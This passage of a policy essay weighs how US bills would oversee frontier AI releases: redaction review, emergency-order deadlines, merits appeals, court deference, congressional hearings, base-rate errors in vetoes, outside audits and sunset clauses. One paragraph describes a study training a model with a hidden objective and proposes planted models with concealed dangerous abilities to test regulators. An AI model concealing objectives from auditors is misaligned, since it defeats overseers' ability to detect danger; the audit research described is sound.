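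The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact an auditor's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their own safeguards, public safety, national security or personal privacy, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, and the under secretary would have to decide within 30 days. Journalists and researchers could not request a review, and the bill exempts these reports from the freedom-of-information law, so outsiders who suspected that a company was hiding an embarrassing result would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

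A developer also needs to see the evidence against it. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. The FRONTIER Act appears to go further, because the secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order in a hearing, with no exception for classified material. A secretary might then have to choose between exposing an intelligence source and leaving the evidence out. Some British courts compromise by using a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party but generally cannot discuss it with that party afterwards.

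The president controls most classification decisions and could use them to suppress an inconvenient finding or hide the weakness of a case against a disfavoured company. Redactions should expire after perhaps two years unless someone independent of both the body and the developer agrees to renew them.

### Deadlines

A developer loses money while a finished model awaits a decision, so the body needs a deadline. The consequence of missing the deadline matters as much as its length. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release but would let developers go ahead if CAISI ran late. It concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Under such a rule, a president who wanted models released could cut CAISI's staff so that it missed its deadlines.

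Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the two months before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and rushed reviews are only one possible explanation.

If the body misses its deadline for a decision, the case could go automatically to an appeal panel, so that the model is neither released nor blocked because of the delay. The time limit should run only from when the application is complete. Otherwise a developer could submit thousands of pages of test results a week before the deadline.

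The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have deadlines on both sides.

| Stage | When the secretary can use it | Longest duration | What the developer can do | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | After a preliminary judgement; without notice if the danger is too close | 45 days | Apply within 10 days for a hearing; the secretary decides within 30 days of the application | Not required; Congress gets a copy within 3 days |
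| Final order | While a provisional order is in force, after the hearing decision or if the developer misses the 10 days | 90 days | Sue in the federal district court in Washington | Required, with redactions |
| Renewal | After a new finding based on current facts | 90 days each time | Sue again | Required, with redactions |

A developer can also ask at any time for the order to be lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a model could stay suspended for years, though the secretary would have to justify the suspension about four times a year. This is sensible because the danger may disappear once the developer improves its safeguards.

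### Appeals on the merits

In an appeal on the merits, someone else re-examines the evidence and can replace the body's decision. A court usually considers only whether the body acted lawfully and reasonably. Merits appeals suit AI because a lawful decision can still rest on misread test results.

*FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) presents the expedited hearing as a protection for developers, since the secretary would have to justify the order. But the secretary would choose the hearing officer and make the final decision on the secretary's own order. The secretary would also have to show only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than most civil courts require.

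The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs does not specify who would hear an appeal. An appeal matters more under the MONITOR Act than under the other two, because a developer whose application is refused or ignored cannot sell its model.

A better design would send appeals to three technical experts who were drawn by lot from a standing list and had no part in the first decision. They could order new tests and would have three weeks to decide, with the model on hold. In a federal agency, the Constitution probably requires that a senior official can overrule them, as it does for patent judges. The statute could at least require the official to sign and publish the reasons for overruling them.

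Whoever chooses the panel can abuse that power. A president who could not persuade the first body might pick a second one that was easier to persuade, so the list of candidates should exist before the dispute, and the panel should be drawn from it in public.

Developers won't appeal against approvals of their own models, so unless someone else can, the panel would correct only the mistakes that cost developers money. In California, a public advocate argues for low bills before the state's utility regulator, in cases that customers have no time to follow. An AI statute could create a similar office with access to the test results and the right to appeal against approvals.

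### Court review

The FRONTIER Act would send lawsuits over emergency orders to one federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. An emergency order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Courts applying that test tend to defer to technical agencies. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judgements about what a frontier model might do are predictions of that kind.

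A provisional order is harder to challenge. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review it until the secretary had issued a final order. If the secretary let it lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it and the public might never learn of it. A secretary could therefore suspend a model for longer than the June controls on Anthropic's models lasted, negotiate concessions in private, and then let the order lapse. The bill limits this by barring a second provisional order on the same facts, and the committees that received copies could object.

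The penalties make early review more important. Breaking an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day per violation, or up to $450 million over 45 days for a single violation, and a wilful offender could go to prison for up to ten years. Lieu's bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. A developer fined under the FRONTIER Act could not argue in its defence that a final order was invalid, so it would have to obey the order while it sued.

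Free-speech law may force Congress to allow earlier lawsuits. The paper *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that limits on releasing an open model or selling access to one would be an "administrative prior restraint", meaning that officials would stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed such restraints only if they were brief, the censor had the burden of proof and a court could decide promptly. A 45-day order with almost no court review would be hard to defend under those rules. But courts haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, and they may treat a program that can attack a network differently from a film.

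The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of what happened in June by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. However, an official who instead cited the danger from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's June letter reportedly did, could argue that the rule did not apply. A judge would then have to decide whether that reason was a pretext.

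Developers can use lawsuits to delay a body's decisions, but a president can abuse those lawsuits too. The Justice Department, which the president controls, represents most federal agencies in court. If a developer sued over a veto, the department could defend the veto half-heartedly or agree to a settlement that allowed the release. Publishing every proposed settlement for comment before a judge approves it would make such abuse more visible.

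### Legislative hearings

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and plan to question officials and companies closely. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey joking about how many subpoenas there will be. They also report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee to protect their own committees' powers. An oversight body could therefore end up answering to several committees that want different things, and the FRONTIER Act would send every emergency order to four committees.

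Legislators can ask why a body takes so long, how it tests models and whether it has enough staff. They should not press members about a case that is still open. In 1955 senators questioned the FTC's chairman about a pending merger case against the flour company Pillsbury and criticised the commission's reasoning. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order because the questioning had interfered with the members' judgement. A court could also throw out an AI commission's decision if a committee chair had demanded to know why the commission had not yet approved a model made in the chair's home state.

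A body could publish a log of every contact from a legislator about a named model. Committees could agree to discuss individual decisions only after the case and any appeal had ended. But even careful hearings will give a distorted picture of the body's work, because one of its two kinds of mistake attracts much more attention than the other.

### Why half the vetoes can be wrong

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and 2 of them are dangerous. The body blocks 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe ones. These numbers are invented, and they are probably generous to the body. On average, it makes

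2 × 0.9 = 1.8 right blocks and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 wrong ones.

So about half the body's vetoes are mistaken, even though it judges any single model quite well. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so vetoing a small share of the safe models produces as many vetoes as catching most of the dangerous ones. The body also lets through one dangerous model every five years on average.

People are more likely to hear about the body's wrong vetoes than its wrong approvals. A developer whose model is vetoed knows the model well, has lawyers and lobbyists, and can point to waiting customers. If a rival releases something similar and nothing bad happens, the body looks foolish. Nobody has the same motive to look for a wrong approval. The developer is content, and the people at risk don't know it until somebody gets hurt, which may take years or never happen.

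Members who want to avoid conflict or hope for a later job in the industry will therefore lean towards approval. After a disaster, they will probably lean towards refusal. Critics have long described this second bias in drug regulators, because people can identify the patients harmed by a bad drug but usually not those who died waiting for a good one.

Suppose criticism of its vetoes makes the body more lenient, so that it now wrongly blocks only 2.5 per cent of safe models but catches only 70 per cent of dangerous ones.

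| Yearly average (invented numbers) | Original body | More lenient body | Body that approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right vetoes | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Wrong vetoes | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Dangerous models approved | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Share of vetoes that are wrong | 51% | 40% | No vetoes |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 94.8% | 96.1% | 95.0% |

The lenient body does better than the original on both of the obvious measures in the last two rows, but it approves three times as many dangerous models. Even the body that approves everything is right slightly more often than the original. If dangerous models do great harm, a legislator who judged the body by its overall accuracy, or by how many of its vetoes were mistaken, would push it to be too lenient.

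The original body makes 0.95 more wrong vetoes than the lenient body and lets through 0.4 fewer dangerous models, or about 2.4 extra wrong vetoes for each dangerous release it prevents. Its extra caution is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong veto. The body can strengthen the case for caution by making wrong vetoes less harmful. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting the secretary restrict a model to particular users or uses instead of suspending it completely.

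### Outside audits and what they should measure

An outside auditor could look for mistakes that draw little attention, but would have to do more than wait for accidents. In a year with two dangerous models, the original body has an 81 per cent chance of approving neither, and the lenient body has a 49 per cent chance. A year without a dangerous approval is therefore weak evidence of whether a body is lenient.

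Planted tests would produce evidence much faster. The auditor could train models to have a hidden dangerous ability, submit them without revealing that they were tests, and count how many the body caught. Out of 20 such models, the original body would catch 18 on average and the lenient one 14. American inspectors have tested airport screeners in a similar way, and in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons and explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts.

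In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a planted test with AI, training a model with a hidden objective and having four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team without that access did not. An AI oversight body might therefore fail planted tests because developers give it too little access. Planted dangers may also be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would not prove that the body catches 90 per cent of real cases.

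The auditor could look for wrong vetoes by retesting a random sample of blocked models a year later, when methods have improved. It could also compare safety incidents among models approved unanimously with incidents among models approved by a split vote. The share of decisions reversed on appeal is a poor measure by itself, because if only developers appeal, members can lower it by approving more models.

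The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit by the Government Accountability Office, covering how many independent verification organisations had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept new firms out, and what threatened their independence from the AI industry. The office would also send recommendations for changes to two congressional committees. The audit could reveal that a few firms had come to depend on the developers they check, but it would not have to cover whether the commerce secretary had suspended the right models or ignored warnings. Congress could require both by adding a sentence to the bill, though the auditors would then need staff who understood model testing and had security clearance.

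A hostile committee chair could abuse an audit by ordering one straight after an unpopular veto, or by choosing a measure on which the body was sure to score badly. The statute should therefore fix the timetable and the main measures in advance. It should also bar the auditor from recommending a different verdict on any individual model.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or a body on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It suits a field that changes quickly, because a body designed for the models of 2027 may be useless by 2032. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew had such a clause for one provision, an override of state laws on how developers build models, which would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill's override of state laws has no end date.

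When an oversight body needs periodic renewal, legislators can threaten to let it lapse. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presides over the Texas senate, held back a routine bill needed to keep the state's medical board in existence because he wanted a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature then renewed the board. An AI body due for renewal within months would have good reason to avoid vetoing a model whose developer had allies in the legislature.

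A body can also expire by accident. Saxena reports that eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package had cleared a House committee by the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If a renewal bill stalled in the same way, a licensing requirement could lapse and every model awaiting a license could go on sale.

Three years would also be too short for some of the current proposals. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so a three-year sunset would give Congress at most a year and a half of results to judge. A better rule would set the first review five years after the body starts work, in a year without a federal election, with the auditor's findings due six months earlier. The body's powers could continue until Congress voted to change or end them. That would put less pressure on Congress to act, but a legislator could no longer close the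 body by doing nothing.
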